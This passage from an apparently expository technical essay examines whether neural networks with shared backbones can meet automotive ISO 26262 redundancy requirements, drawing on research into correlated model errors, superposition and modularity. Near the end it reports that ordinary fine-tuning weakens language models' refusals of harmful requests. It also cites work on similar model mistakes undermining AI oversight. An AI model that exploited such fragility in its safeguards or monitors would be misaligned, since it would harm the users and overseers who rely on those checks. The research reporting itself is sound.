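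These percentages measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong (the joint failure rate). The distinction matters for pedestrian detectors because a detector can miss a person in only one way. If two detectors both miss someone, they give the same wrong answer, and comparing their outputs will not reveal the error. The relevant measure is therefore how often they fail on the same image.

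Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that comes closer to this. It starts from the share of cases in which two models agree, subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy, and divides by the largest possible excess:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

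Independent models score 0, and 1 is the maximum. The full version also accounts for whether the models give different wrong answers and how confident each model is, but for yes-or-no decisions, right and wrong answers alone are enough to calculate the score. Goel and colleagues found that leading language models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

For the two braking channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands and share a tenth of their failures, the formula gives a κ of about 0.1. The channels are both right or both wrong in about 99.82% of cases, compared with 99.8002% if they were independent. This κ seems low on a scale that ends at 1, but the channels fail together a hundred times as often as independence predicts. A κ that a study reports as "low similarity" could therefore still be high enough to rule out the reliability that a safety engineer hoped to gain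 from using two models.

Newer measurements show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A braking system could make better use of this than a vote does, by braking whenever either channel reports a pedestrian. But every false alarm in either channel would then stop the car too, and sudden braking in traffic is also a hazard.

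*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The gap between models and people is better evidence of shared flaws than the 0.77 alone, because an event that nobody could have foreseen produces the same error in every good forecaster.

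### Two heads on one backbone

The language models in these studies had separate weights, and many had different developers. Two heads on one backbone share the camera image, most of their weights and usually their training data. None of the studies measured such heads, so the studies' numbers do not apply to them. But there is a direct argument that the heads cannot be independent.

Suppose the backbone produces the same output for an empty road at night and for the same road with a pedestrian in dark clothes. Each head receives only that output, so it must give the same answer for both images. Empty roads are far more common, so training will usually push both heads towards "no pedestrian". Designing the heads differently or training them separately cannot recover the information the backbone has lost. If the backbone loses one pedestrian in 10,000 this way, the pair will miss at least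 about that many, even if both heads are perfect.

In the invented network from the first section, a second head can catch an error in the first head but not one in the backbone they share. The pedestrian head computes p = u − 0.3v, where u signals a pedestrian and v signals free kerb space, and it fails beside the huge empty lot. Suppose a second head computes q = u, and the car brakes if either p or q exceeds 0.5. Beside the lot, q is 1, so the car brakes despite the first head's error. But if a pedestrian in an unusual rain cape steps out and the backbone outputs u = 0, then q is 0, p is 0 or less, and the car drives on.

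A developer could still decompose the part above the backbone. Each head would be B(D), while the backbone would keep ASIL D because a fault in it defeats both heads. The rule that combines the heads would also keep ASIL D, since the standard generally does not allow decomposition for the element that selects or switches between channels. Meeting ASIL D should not be hard for a one-line rule such as "brake if either head exceeds 0.5". It would be much harder for the backbone, which does most of the computing and holds most of what the network has learned, and splitting the heads does not make the backbone easier to assess.

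### Three views on structure inside a network

Researchers disagree about whether developers can find or build better boundaries than this. Salay and colleagues are sceptical of boundaries inside a trained network because its structure may change whenever it is retrained. For decomposition, this means developers would have to repeat the analysis of dependent failures after each training run. Salay and colleagues base their argument on how training works and report no experiment that measures how much the structure changes.

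They prefer redundancy between networks. ISO 26262 highly recommends independent parallel redundancy for software at ASIL D, and they suggest using several pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets, so that disagreement between them reveals a possible failure. This removes the shared backbone. But if all the recognisers miss the same person, there is no disagreement to detect, and measurements on language models suggest that this would happen more often than chance predicts. The developers would still have to measure how often their recognisers fail together.

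Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, are more hopeful that a network can be divided internally. Working at the car supplier Continental, they proposed splitting a trained network at points where its activations represent a concept a person can name, such as a foot or a head. They find a concept by looking for a direction in the activations that separates images with it from images without it. They would then delete weak connections, cut the network into smaller networks at the named points, retrain where necessary and assess each piece. They would also train the network to represent chosen concepts. In principle this answers part of Salay's objection, because developers would require the same named outputs after every retraining instead of hoping to find them again.

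Their experiment tested only the search for concepts. They took a network that recognised 15 kinds of traffic sign with 98.2% accuracy and looked for the digits on speed-limit signs. For the digit 3, the areas marked by the best method had an average overlap score of 0.473 with the true areas, where 1 is a perfect match. They did not split the network into parts, and they left pedestrian detection for later work.

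Splitting a network cleanly into two parts would still not produce the redundancy that ASIL decomposition needs. Schwalbe and Schels mention dividing a driving network into one part that describes the surroundings and another that plans the path. These parts work in series, so neither meets the safety goal by itself. The planner cannot avoid a pedestrian missing from the description, and the description alone does not steer the car. A defined interface between the parts does let engineers test each one separately and check rules at the boundary, for instance that a detected head should normally belong to a detected person.

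*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct claim about decomposition. Its design has separate encoders for camera images, depth maps and measurements from LiDAR, a laser scanner. Each encoder turns its raw input into features in a shared latent space, where a transformer combines them. Decoders then produce outputs such as the positions of objects or driving commands. If the camera fails, the LiDAR encoder still supplies features. Kirchner and colleagues call this "directly analogous" to redundant subsystems under ASIL decomposition, and compare the combining step to a hardware voter.

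Using different sensors removes one common cause of failure, since darkness that blinds a camera hardly affects a LiDAR. But the design fails the requirement that each element meet the safety goal alone. The camera and LiDAR encoders produce only features, and both need the shared transformer and decoder to turn those features into a braking decision. A fault in either shared part defeats every sensor at once. These parts would have to keep the original ASIL, and unlike a simple voter, they are large trained networks.

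The encoders can also interfere with each other where their features are combined. A transformer combines them by attention, which scores each item, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted average. If one camera item and one LiDAR item both score 2, each gets a weight of 0.5. If a faulty camera encoder produces an item that scores 6, that item's weight rises to 0.98 and the LiDAR item's falls to 0.02, even though the LiDAR encoder is working correctly. This is a cascading failure, which a hardware voter is designed to prevent. Training might teach the transformer to ignore a broken camera, but the developers would have to show that it does so for faults that never occurred in training.

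The implementation described by Kirchner and colleagues keeps the two sensors less separate than the general design does. It projects the LiDAR points onto the camera's image plane, fills the gaps to make a depth map and aligns the map with the camera image. A single Vision Transformer, a transformer for images, then converts the combined data into input for the main transformer. An error in the alignment or in this encoder therefore affects the data from both sensors. The main transformer also receives the driver's spoken or typed requests, including those about infotainment. This creates a coexistence problem as well as the decomposition problem, because an input that would normally be QM can influence how the car responds to pedestrians.

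Kirchner and colleagues present a concept without experiments and leave the verification of independence to future work. The standard requires that verification before any reduction of the ASIL. A design closer to real decomposition would give the camera and the LiDAR each its own complete network, able to request braking, with a simple rule to combine the two decisions. That design would need two backbones, so the developers would lose the saving that led them to share one.

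### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO has since issued *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), guidance that adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to systems with learned components. It covers malfunctions and cases where a model performs too poorly without malfunctioning. It adds an account of how errors arise in AI systems, a safety life cycle that addresses training data, methods for deriving requirements and analysing safety, and measures for after release, including retraining and renewed approval.

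Two of its annexes are relevant to parts inside a network. One covers identifying software units within systems based on neural networks, and the other covers architectural measures. In an August 2024 draft, ISO listed redundancy among those measures. Both annexes are informative, meaning they offer guidance but set no binding requirements. No heading in the document's table of contents mentions ASIL decomposition or dependent failures.

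According to the introduction, AI applications are too varied and change too fast for detailed requirements to ensure an acceptably low risk, so developers are to construct an argument for each project. The document also does not focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, according to ISO's summary, and ISO has already marked it for revision. A developer who wants to treat two heads as independent elements must therefore still justify their independence under the general rules of ISO 26262, with evidence about the particular network in the car.

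## Why do trained networks share parts between functions?

The invented network keeps its pedestrian signal u and its free-space signal v in separate activations. Real networks usually spread each property over many activations and use each activation for many properties, because this lowers the average error that training minimizes.

### Features as directions

Researchers call a property that a network represents, such as "pedestrian here", a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat each feature as a direction in the space of activations. Suppose a layer has only two activations and stores "pedestrian" along (0.6, 0.8) and "free space" along (0.8, −0.6). A scene with a pedestrian at strength 1 and free space at strength 0.5 then produces the activations

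1 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.5 × (0.8, −0.6) = (1, 0.5)

To read the pedestrian value, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in the pedestrian direction and adds the results: 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. The same calculation with the free-space direction gives 0.5.

Both activations are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated features, and switching off either one would damage both functions. But the two readings are exact because the directions are at right angles. Engineers could rotate the coordinates until each feature had its own position, and then protect those positions. Polysemantic activations are therefore weak evidence that two functions disturb each other. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) add that polysemantic activations appear even in networks with more than enough activations to give each feature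 its own. Random starting weights can attach several features to the same activation, and training may leave them there.

Rotation no longer helps once a layer stores more features than it has activations, an arrangement called superposition. A space with d dimensions can fit at most d directions at right angles to each other, so any additional direction must overlap with some of them. Reading one feature along its direction then also picks up part of another, an effect called interference or cross-talk.

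### Two features in one activation

Shi and colleagues give a small example that also applies to the car. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and the backbone has a single activation h, equal to the pedestrian feature minus the free-space feature. The pedestrian head outputs h when h is positive and zero otherwise. The parking head does the same with −h.

| Scene | h | Pedestrian reading | Free-space reading |
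|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Free space only | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row is wrong. If each feature appears in 1% of images, independently of the other, both appear together in 0.01%. Both readings are then off by 1, so the average squared error per image is 2 × 0.0001 = 0.0002. A backbone that used the activation only for pedestrians would miss every free space, for an average error of 0.01, fifty times as large. In general, if each feature appears in a fraction p of images, the average error is 2p² with sharing and p without it, so sharing gives a smaller error whenever p is below one half.

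The pedestrian function does worse. It would make no errors if it had its own activation, but with a shared one it misses one pedestrian in a hundred, and every pedestrian it misses is next to a free parking space. A better head could not fix this, because a head cannot recover information that the backbone has lost.

### What training does with too many features

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training finds such arrangements by itself. They generated lists of artificial features, x, in which each feature was zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A small network had to squeeze each list into fewer activations, h, and rebuild it as x′:

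h = Wx

x′ = f(Wᵀh + b)

Here f replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of W is the direction of one feature. The loss was the sum of the features' squared errors, each weighted by that feature's importance.

With five features and two activations, the result depended on sparsity. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs, with each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. In a regular pentagon, a feature at strength 1 adds about 0.31 to the readings of its two neighbours and subtracts about 0.81 from the readings of the other two. The function f removes the negative errors, and a slightly negative b removes most of the small positive ones. Networks without f could not filter out these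 errors and never stored more features than they had dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one activation to find when features begin to overlap. They varied how often the features were active and how important the second was compared with the first. The networks either dropped the second feature, stored it in superposition or dedicated the activation to it, and they shifted abruptly between these outcomes. A modest change in the training data could therefore make a separate feature overlap with another.

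In the toy model, more important features kept their own dimensions for longer, but at high sparsity even the most important ones overlapped. Increasing the weight of the pedestrian loss may therefore not be enough to keep pedestrian features separate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, suggests that safety-critical features may need cleaner directions than rare ones. However, some safety-critical features are also rare, and *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) found that more frequent features get more room and have less cross-talk. A wheelchair user at night matters as much as any other pedestrian, but a feature for that case would get little room because the training images seldom contain one.

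Features that never appeared together tended to end up in opposite directions, where they increase the training loss least. The −0.3v in the invented network adds little to the training loss for the same reason.

Networks can also use the same neurons for several calculations. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute value of 100 features, which would take 200 neurons if each feature had its own. When the features were rare enough, every neuron served many of them. In a later experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, described by Shi and colleagues, the amount of sharing depended on how errors were penalised. The network had 50 neurons to process 100 features. When it was trained on squared error, it handled half the features and dropped the rest. When it was trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes far more heavily,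 each neuron served 10 to 12 features.

### How much overlap is unavoidable

A result that Lloyd Welch published in 1974 sets a minimum on the overlap. The overlap of two directions of length 1 is their dot product, which is 0 at right angles and 1 if they coincide. Among n such directions in d dimensions, with n larger than d, at least one pair must overlap by

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

or more, ignoring the sign. The proof starts from the table of all n × n dot products. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most d of them are not zero. The squares of all the entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when the d eigenvalues are equal, and then comes to n²/d. Subtracting the n diagonal entries and dividing by the n(n − 1) others gives an average squared overlap of at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)). Some pair must reach the average.

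For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is about 0.015. Suppose every overlap has this size, and the pedestrian feature and 100 others are all active at strength 1. Each of the others shifts the pedestrian reading up or down by 0.015. If the signs are random, the shifts mostly cancel, and the typical total is √100 × 0.015, or about 0.15. If all 100 shifts are negative, the total is about −1.5, and the reading falls from 1 to −0.5.

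The bound applies to the whole set of features, so it does not force any particular feature to overlap with others. A designer could reserve one dimension for "pedestrian" and pack the other 99,999 features into the remaining 4,095 dimensions. The bound for those features would rise only from 0.015302 to 0.015304. A separate pedestrian feature is therefore geometrically possible with almost no increase in the minimum overlap among the rest, but nothing in ordinary training favors one. A real detector also relies on many features, such as legs, wheels and shadows, and the parking function uses some of them.

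### Average loss and the worst case

Cross-talk of 0.15 adds only about 0.02 to the average squared error of the pedestrian reading, whereas dropping the feature would add 1 to the squared error every time a pedestrian appeared. Training therefore keeps the feature despite the cross-talk. The worst case hardly affects this result because it is so rare. If the 100 signs were independent coin tosses, all of them would be negative once in 2¹⁰⁰ scenes, so no training set would contain such a scene.

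A safety argument cannot rely on those odds. Even with random signs, cross-talk would pull the pedestrian reading below a braking threshold of 0.5 about once in 2,000 scenes, far too often for emergency braking. The signs are also not random. The same features are active together every time the car drives through a crowded car park at dusk, so if their overlaps all lower the pedestrian reading, the car fails there repeatedly. To rule this out, engineers would have to show that no real scene activates a harmful combination of features, and there are far too many combinations to test.

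Someone might also produce a harmful combination on purpose. Elhage and colleagues changed the inputs of their toy networks by up to a tenth of the average input size, choosing the changes that did the most damage. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to such changes.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) studied how many activations a layer needs if one fixed linear step, such as the first step of an output head, must read every feature correctly. If the guarantee has to hold for every combination of k active features, the number grows nearly with k². Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proved that it grows only in proportion to k if the readings need only be right with high probability on each input. Doubling the number of active features would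 then require about four times as many activations for the full guarantee, but about twice as many for typical scenes.

A non-linear reading method can also work with a width roughly proportional to k, because it can exploit how few features are active. But some collisions can't be resolved by any method. Shi and colleagues give the example of three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If all three features are active at the same strength, they cancel to zero, so that scene can't be distinguished from an empty one.

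### Overlap in larger models

In the toy models, the researchers chose the features. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a large network, so superposition is harder to measure there. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, looked at the output layers of four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The output layer holds one direction for each token, a word or piece of a word. There are often more than fifty thousand tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions. Liu and colleagues found that the tokens were in superposition and that the average squared overlap between their directions fell roughly in proportion to 1/width, as one would expect from the Welch bound.

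Liu and colleagues also used superposition to explain a scaling law, the regular fall in a model's loss as it grows. In their toy model with strong superposition, the loss was proportional to 1/width. In the language models, the part of the loss that depended on size was proportional to width^(−0.91 ± 0.04). Among toy networks of equal width, those with more superposition had a lower loss. Liu and colleagues therefore propose encouraging superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones, whereas a safety engineer would want to discourage it.

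These results provide only narrow evidence about large models. Shi and colleagues point out that Liu's team treated tokens as the features and did not measure the intermediate layers, where most of a model's computation happens. An exponent close to the predicted one also does not prove that overlap causes the fall in loss. All four families are language models, so the overlap in a driving network remains to be measured.

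### What sharing saves

Two functions can share parts of a network because they use the same feature or because their different features overlap. In the running example, both heads use the kerb's position. A single kerb feature takes fewer weights than two separate ones, and the backbone can learn it from both the parking images and the pedestrian images. Sharing therefore reduces the data needed, which helps most when one function has few examples. However, a fault in the kerb feature reaches both heads, even if that feature's direction doesn't overlap with any other feature's.

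Overlap between features mainly lets a network use narrower layers. A layer that connects 4,096 activations to another 4,096 has about 17 million weights. If each of 100,000 features had its own activation, the same layer would need 10 billion weights, about 600 times as many. Elhage and colleagues describe a network in superposition as a noisy simulation of a much larger one. Claims that superposition also reduces the data a network needs, or makes it more robust, have less support, and Shi and colleagues consider them unestablished in general.

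### Would a wider network remove the overlap?

If features overlap for lack of room, a wider network should help. For 100,000 features, with 100 others active, the Welch bound gives these values:

| Width | Overlap | Typical cross-talk | Worst case | Weights in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.0153 | 0.15 | 1.53 | 17 million |
| 16,384 | 0.0071 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 268 million |
| 32,768 | 0.0045 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 1.1 billion |
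| 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 billion |

With a layer eight times the original width, the pedestrian reading could no longer fall below 0.5 if training found the best possible arrangement and no more than 100 other features were ever active at once. The wider layer would have 64 times as many weights.

The table also assumes that the number of stored features stays the same, but in Guo's experiments it did not. Guo and colleagues trained toy networks on 10,000 features, with 50 active on average, and gradually increased the width. The networks first used the extra room to store features they had previously dropped, and at every width tested they stored more features than they had dimensions. Guo and colleagues also proved that a network with a separate dimension for each stored feature can always lower its average loss by storing one more feature, as long as features are rare and independent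 and some remain unstored. The gain is on the order of p, the chance that a feature is active, while the added error is on the order of p². With 50 of 10,000 features active, p is 0.005 and p² is 0.000025.

The objection does hold once there is a dimension for every feature. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Stevinson and colleagues in which the network's width equalled the known number of classes it had to distinguish. The learned directions were at right angles, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. However, nobody knows how many features a driving scene contains, and Guo's results suggest that a wider network would start to represent finer ones.

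A network without any overlap could still fail the non-interference condition. In the invented network, the pedestrian head subtracts 0.3v although u and v do not overlap. Extra width lets a network store two features separately, but later layers can still combine them.

### Taking a trained network apart

Instead of preventing superposition, researchers can try to undo it after training. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. It turns each set of activations into a much longer list in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds the original activations from that list. Its loss adds the rebuilding error to a penalty for using many entries:

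L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (penalty for active entries)

Here x is the original set of activations and x̂ is the rebuilt one. Researchers hope that each entry corresponds to one feature. They have extracted millions of directions from language models this way, and many respond to things a person can name.

The entries are still unreliable as a list of parts. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how an entry for punctuation marks may split into separate entries for commas, full stops and question marks. A general entry can also develop holes. An entry for female names may fail to activate on "Mary" because a more specific entry already covers that name. A "pedestrian" entry with a hole for children on scooters would be dangerous in a safety argument, because it would look complete in most tests. *C²R* (2026) proves, for a simplified case with two entries,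 that the usual penalties favour such splits and holes over a solution without them.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained autoencoders of different sizes. Small ones missed features, and the features in large ones were often combinations of simpler features, so the list of features depends on the size the researcher picks. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. Even a perfect autoencoder would only describe the network, and the weights that run in the car would still have all their overlaps.

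Parameter decomposition works on the weights themselves. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced it on toy networks, and Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended it to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

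W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece reads the activations along one direction, v, and writes its result along another, u. A correction term makes up any difference between the sum of the pieces and the original weights. Training then looks for a set of pieces where only a few matter on any given input. To check that the others don't matter, the method weakens or removes them in the combinations that damage the output most. Because this check searches for the worst case, it is closer to a safety test than an average score would be.

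Bushnaq and colleagues found pieces with roles that people could understand, and changed how the model predicts emotions by editing some of them by hand. They also found that pieces in the attention layers typically spanned several attention heads, the parallel units that make up such a layer. A partition around one attention head would therefore split a computation.

The worst-case search leaves two gaps in a non-interference argument. It runs on example inputs, so it does not cover scenes unlike them. It also only weakens or removes pieces, so it does not test for failures like the one in the invented network, which failed because v grew to twice its usual maximum. Even a clean piece may serve more than one function. If the method found the weights that detect kerbs in the running example, both heads would still depend on them.

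## Does changing the rest of a model disturb its safety behaviour?

Superposition lets functions overlap, but training might still give each function mostly its own part of the network. Engineers could then update the parking function without changing pedestrian detection. Researchers have looked for such parts in trained networks, and have also changed networks for one purpose and measured the effect on their other behaviour.

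### Clusters in the weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for separate parts in the weights alone. They treated each neuron as a point and each weight as a link, with the weight's absolute value as its strength. An algorithm sorted the neurons into 12 clusters, trying to keep the strong links inside them. The measure of success was the share of a cluster's link strength that leads out of it, which is zero if the clusters are fully separate. To see what training had contributed, they shuffled the weights within each layer and measured again. Averaged over the 12 clusters, their results come to:

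| Image classifier | Share leaving a cluster, trained | Share leaving a cluster, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Small network for handwritten digits, pruned to a tenth of its weights | 74% | 77% |
| The same, with clusters built into the starting weights | 48% | 77% |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 65% | 68% |
| ResNet-50 (photographs) | 34% | 35% |
| Inception-V3 (photographs) | 24% | 24% |

Training organises the weights a little, but most of the link strength in the ordinary digit network still crosses cluster boundaries. Inception-V3 has the clearest clusters, probably because its designers gave it parallel branches, and shuffling its weights hardly changes its score. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier paper in the same line of work, calls its trained networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". A cluster also need not correspond to any function that matters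 for safety.

### Weights that one task needs

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) instead started with a function and looked for the weights it needed. They trained a network, froze its weights and then trained a mask that switches each weight on or off. The mask's loss rewarded good performance on one chosen task and penalised every weight left on, so the weights that remained were roughly those the task needed. Inverting the mask removes those weights and shows what the rest of the network can still do.

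In one experiment, each network had to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. The networks learned addition twice, although a single shared adder would have been enough. With the weights for the first sum removed, an ordinary layered network got 20% of the first sums right and 94% of the second. A recurrent network, which processes its input in repeated steps, got 2% and 100% right.

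The separation was weaker when a network added or multiplied the same two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The operations then shared many weights in the first and last layers and fewer in between. Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depends more on common inputs and outputs than on how similar two tasks are. They also warned that even the separation they found might be too weak to prevent interference. The two heads in the running example have separate outputs but use the same camera image, so this evidence suggests they would share weights mainly in the early layers.

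### Circuits in language models

A circuit in a language model is a small set of parts that together produce a behaviour. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared how GPT-2 Medium completes a sentence with the right person's name and how it picks the colour of an object from a list. Of the 32 most important attention heads, 25 served both tasks. Both tasks require finding a repeated word and copying something from the earlier text, so the model had reused a general mechanism.

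The answer also depends on the size of the parts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, first from whole attention heads and layer blocks and then from single neurons. With the larger parts, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With single neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. But the neurons varied between examples, and those that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only 3.9% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 88.6% for the larger parts. An engineer protecting a function would need parts that are both specific to it and stable across examples, and neither size provided both.

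Li and Subramani also compared two methods of finding circuits, and the choice of method made more difference than the choice of task. When the two methods were used on the same task, their circuits made of larger parts had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. When one of the methods was used on two different tasks, its circuits had an overlap of 0.56.

The strongest evidence for natural separation comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task they wrote pairs of nearly identical prompts with different correct answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then estimated how much each neuron contributed:

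effect ≈ (activation on the other prompt − activation on this prompt) × gradient

The gradient measures how fast the model's preference for the correct answer changes with that neuron's activation. Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and replaced their activations with those from the other prompt. This lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain, but by only 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The language neurons were the most specific, as replacing their activations lowered accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% in other domains.

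In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) found no such separation between academic subjects. They recorded the average activity of 939,008 neurons in three smaller models on four groups of subjects, including quantitative subjects and the humanities. No neuron had more than 60% of its activity in one group. A simple classifier could still identify the group from the activations with over 85% accuracy, even though no neurons were reserved for any one group.

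When Armstrong and colleagues compared English, Spanish, Chinese and program code, about 1% of the neurons passed the same 60% mark. Switching off the neurons most selective for one of the four badly damaged the models' performance on that one and had almost no effect on the other three. But switching off the code neurons also damaged performance on mathematical word problems written in English, where accuracy fell by 16 to 24 points more than it did after switching off the same number of random neurons. A developer who had tested only the three human languages would have concluded that nothing else depended on the code neurons.

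Han's and Armstrong's results do not necessarily contradict each other, because the models differed in size, the tasks divided knowledge differently, and activity is not the same as causal effect. But the choice of measurement can also change the result within one model. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, studied Command A+, a model that sends each piece of text to a few of many parallel sub-networks called experts. Of the six groups of experts they chose in advance to test, only one proved to be a robust module. The Spanish experts looked separate on one collection of texts, but on another, removing them also damaged the model's Arabic. The mathematics experts looked separate when the researchers measured the probability of the correct solution, but not when they measured accuracy.

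A very small overlap between the weights used for two functions is only weak evidence that the functions are independent. In *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) selected the weights with the largest gradients for each of six kinds of thinking, such as remembering and evaluating. The sets overlapped by less than 0.002%, but Jiang and colleagues warn that this is not "proof of strict functional independence".

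### Concentrated does not mean protected

Several studies have found that a language model's refusal of harmful requests depends on a small share of its weights or on a few directions in its activations. This may help engineers monitor refusal, but it does not protect it, because ordinary training on unrelated data can change those weights, which can make refusal fail.

These experiments also mostly test the effect of removing part of a model. In the invented network, setting the parking signal v to zero never lowers the pedestrian score, so a removal test would miss the failure that occurs when v grows. The average loss of 2.5% across domains in Han's experiment would be far too high for a braking function that is allowed to fail only once in 1,000 demands.

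It is also hard to decide which weights to protect. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weight Patching* that a part can look important because it passes on a signal that other parts produce. They copied weights from a model trained to follow instructions into its base model, one part at a time, and measured how much of the trained model's internal response to an instruction this reproduced. The weights that reproduced it were mostly in early layers, while attention heads in the middle layers collected and passed on the result. Protecting only those attention heads would leave the weights that produce the behaviour open to change.

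### When two tasks pull on the same weights

In joint training, two tasks can require opposite changes to a shared weight. Suppose the backbone in the running example has only two weights. At some point in training, the gradients of the two losses are

g_ped = (2, 1) and g_park = (−4, 2)

The pedestrian loss would fall if the first weight went down, while the parking loss would fall if it went up. Engineers measure the conflict by the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they are opposite:

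cosine = (2 × (−4) + 1 × 2) / (√5 × √20) = −6 / 10 = −0.6

With equal weight on both losses, the combined gradient is (−2, 3). A gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.01 changes the weights by (0.02, −0.03). The parking loss then changes by about −4 × 0.02 + 2 × (−0.03) = −0.14, and the pedestrian loss by about 2 × 0.02 + 1 × (−0.03) = +0.01. The total loss falls by about 0.13, so training appears to go well while pedestrian detection gets slightly worse.

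The pedestrian loss can fall even when the cosine is negative. If the parking loss had half the weight, the same calculation would give a fall of 0.02 in the pedestrian loss, compared with 0.05 from training on pedestrians alone. In general, a small training step raises the pedestrian loss only if the part of the weighted parking gradient that opposes the pedestrian gradient is larger than the pedestrian gradient itself. *An Exploratory Study of Frequency-Aware Task Weighting for YOLOv8-Based Unified Driving Perception* (2026) adds that tasks can differ in the size of their losses, their noise and how fast the model learns them, so one task may dominate the shared features even without a direct conflict.

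Published measurements from driving perception show modest average losses when one network is trained on several tasks. YOLOP is a network that detects vehicles, marks the drivable area and finds lane lines. According to *RMT-PPAD* (2025), training it on all three tasks together lowered every score except recall, the share of real vehicles that the network finds, compared with training on each task separately. *Radar-Camera BEV Multi-Task Learning with Cross-Task Attention Bridge* (2026) reports a combined detection score of 55.7 for a network that also labels areas of the road scene and 56.8 for one that only detects objects. When a connection was added to let the two tasks exchange information, the detection score was 55.6.

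Joint training can also help. In the FisheyeMultiNet parking system, vehicle detection scored slightly higher in the joint network than in a separate one. Whether joint training helps or hurts depends on the tasks, and it can change during training. *Probabilistic Hyper-Graphs using Multiple Randomly Masked Autoencoders for Semi-supervised Multi-modal Multi-task Learning* (2025) describes a vision model that labels objects and estimates distances and the orientation of surfaces. The three tasks reached their best scores at different points in training, so the developers kept three saved versions of the network, one for each task. This lost the savings in memory and computing time that sharing is supposed to bring.

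Like the FisheyeMultiNet scores, all of these are averages, so they do not show which objects a joint network has started to miss.

### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Developers often adapt a finished language model by fine-tuning it, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. These examples usually don't include the original safety data, so no loss term penalises an update that weakens refusals. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested this with ordinary collections of instructions and helpful answers. After fine-tuning on one of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to roughly 30% of the test requests, up from about 5%. For a small Llama 2 chat model, the share rose from under 1% to about 16%.

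Further training can weaken other abilities in the same way. Jiang and colleagues trained a small model on a long sequence of general instructions. Its score on school mathematics fell from 66.9% to 39.3% when training could change every weight, but was 67.6% when training could change only the weights that seemed relevant to each instruction.

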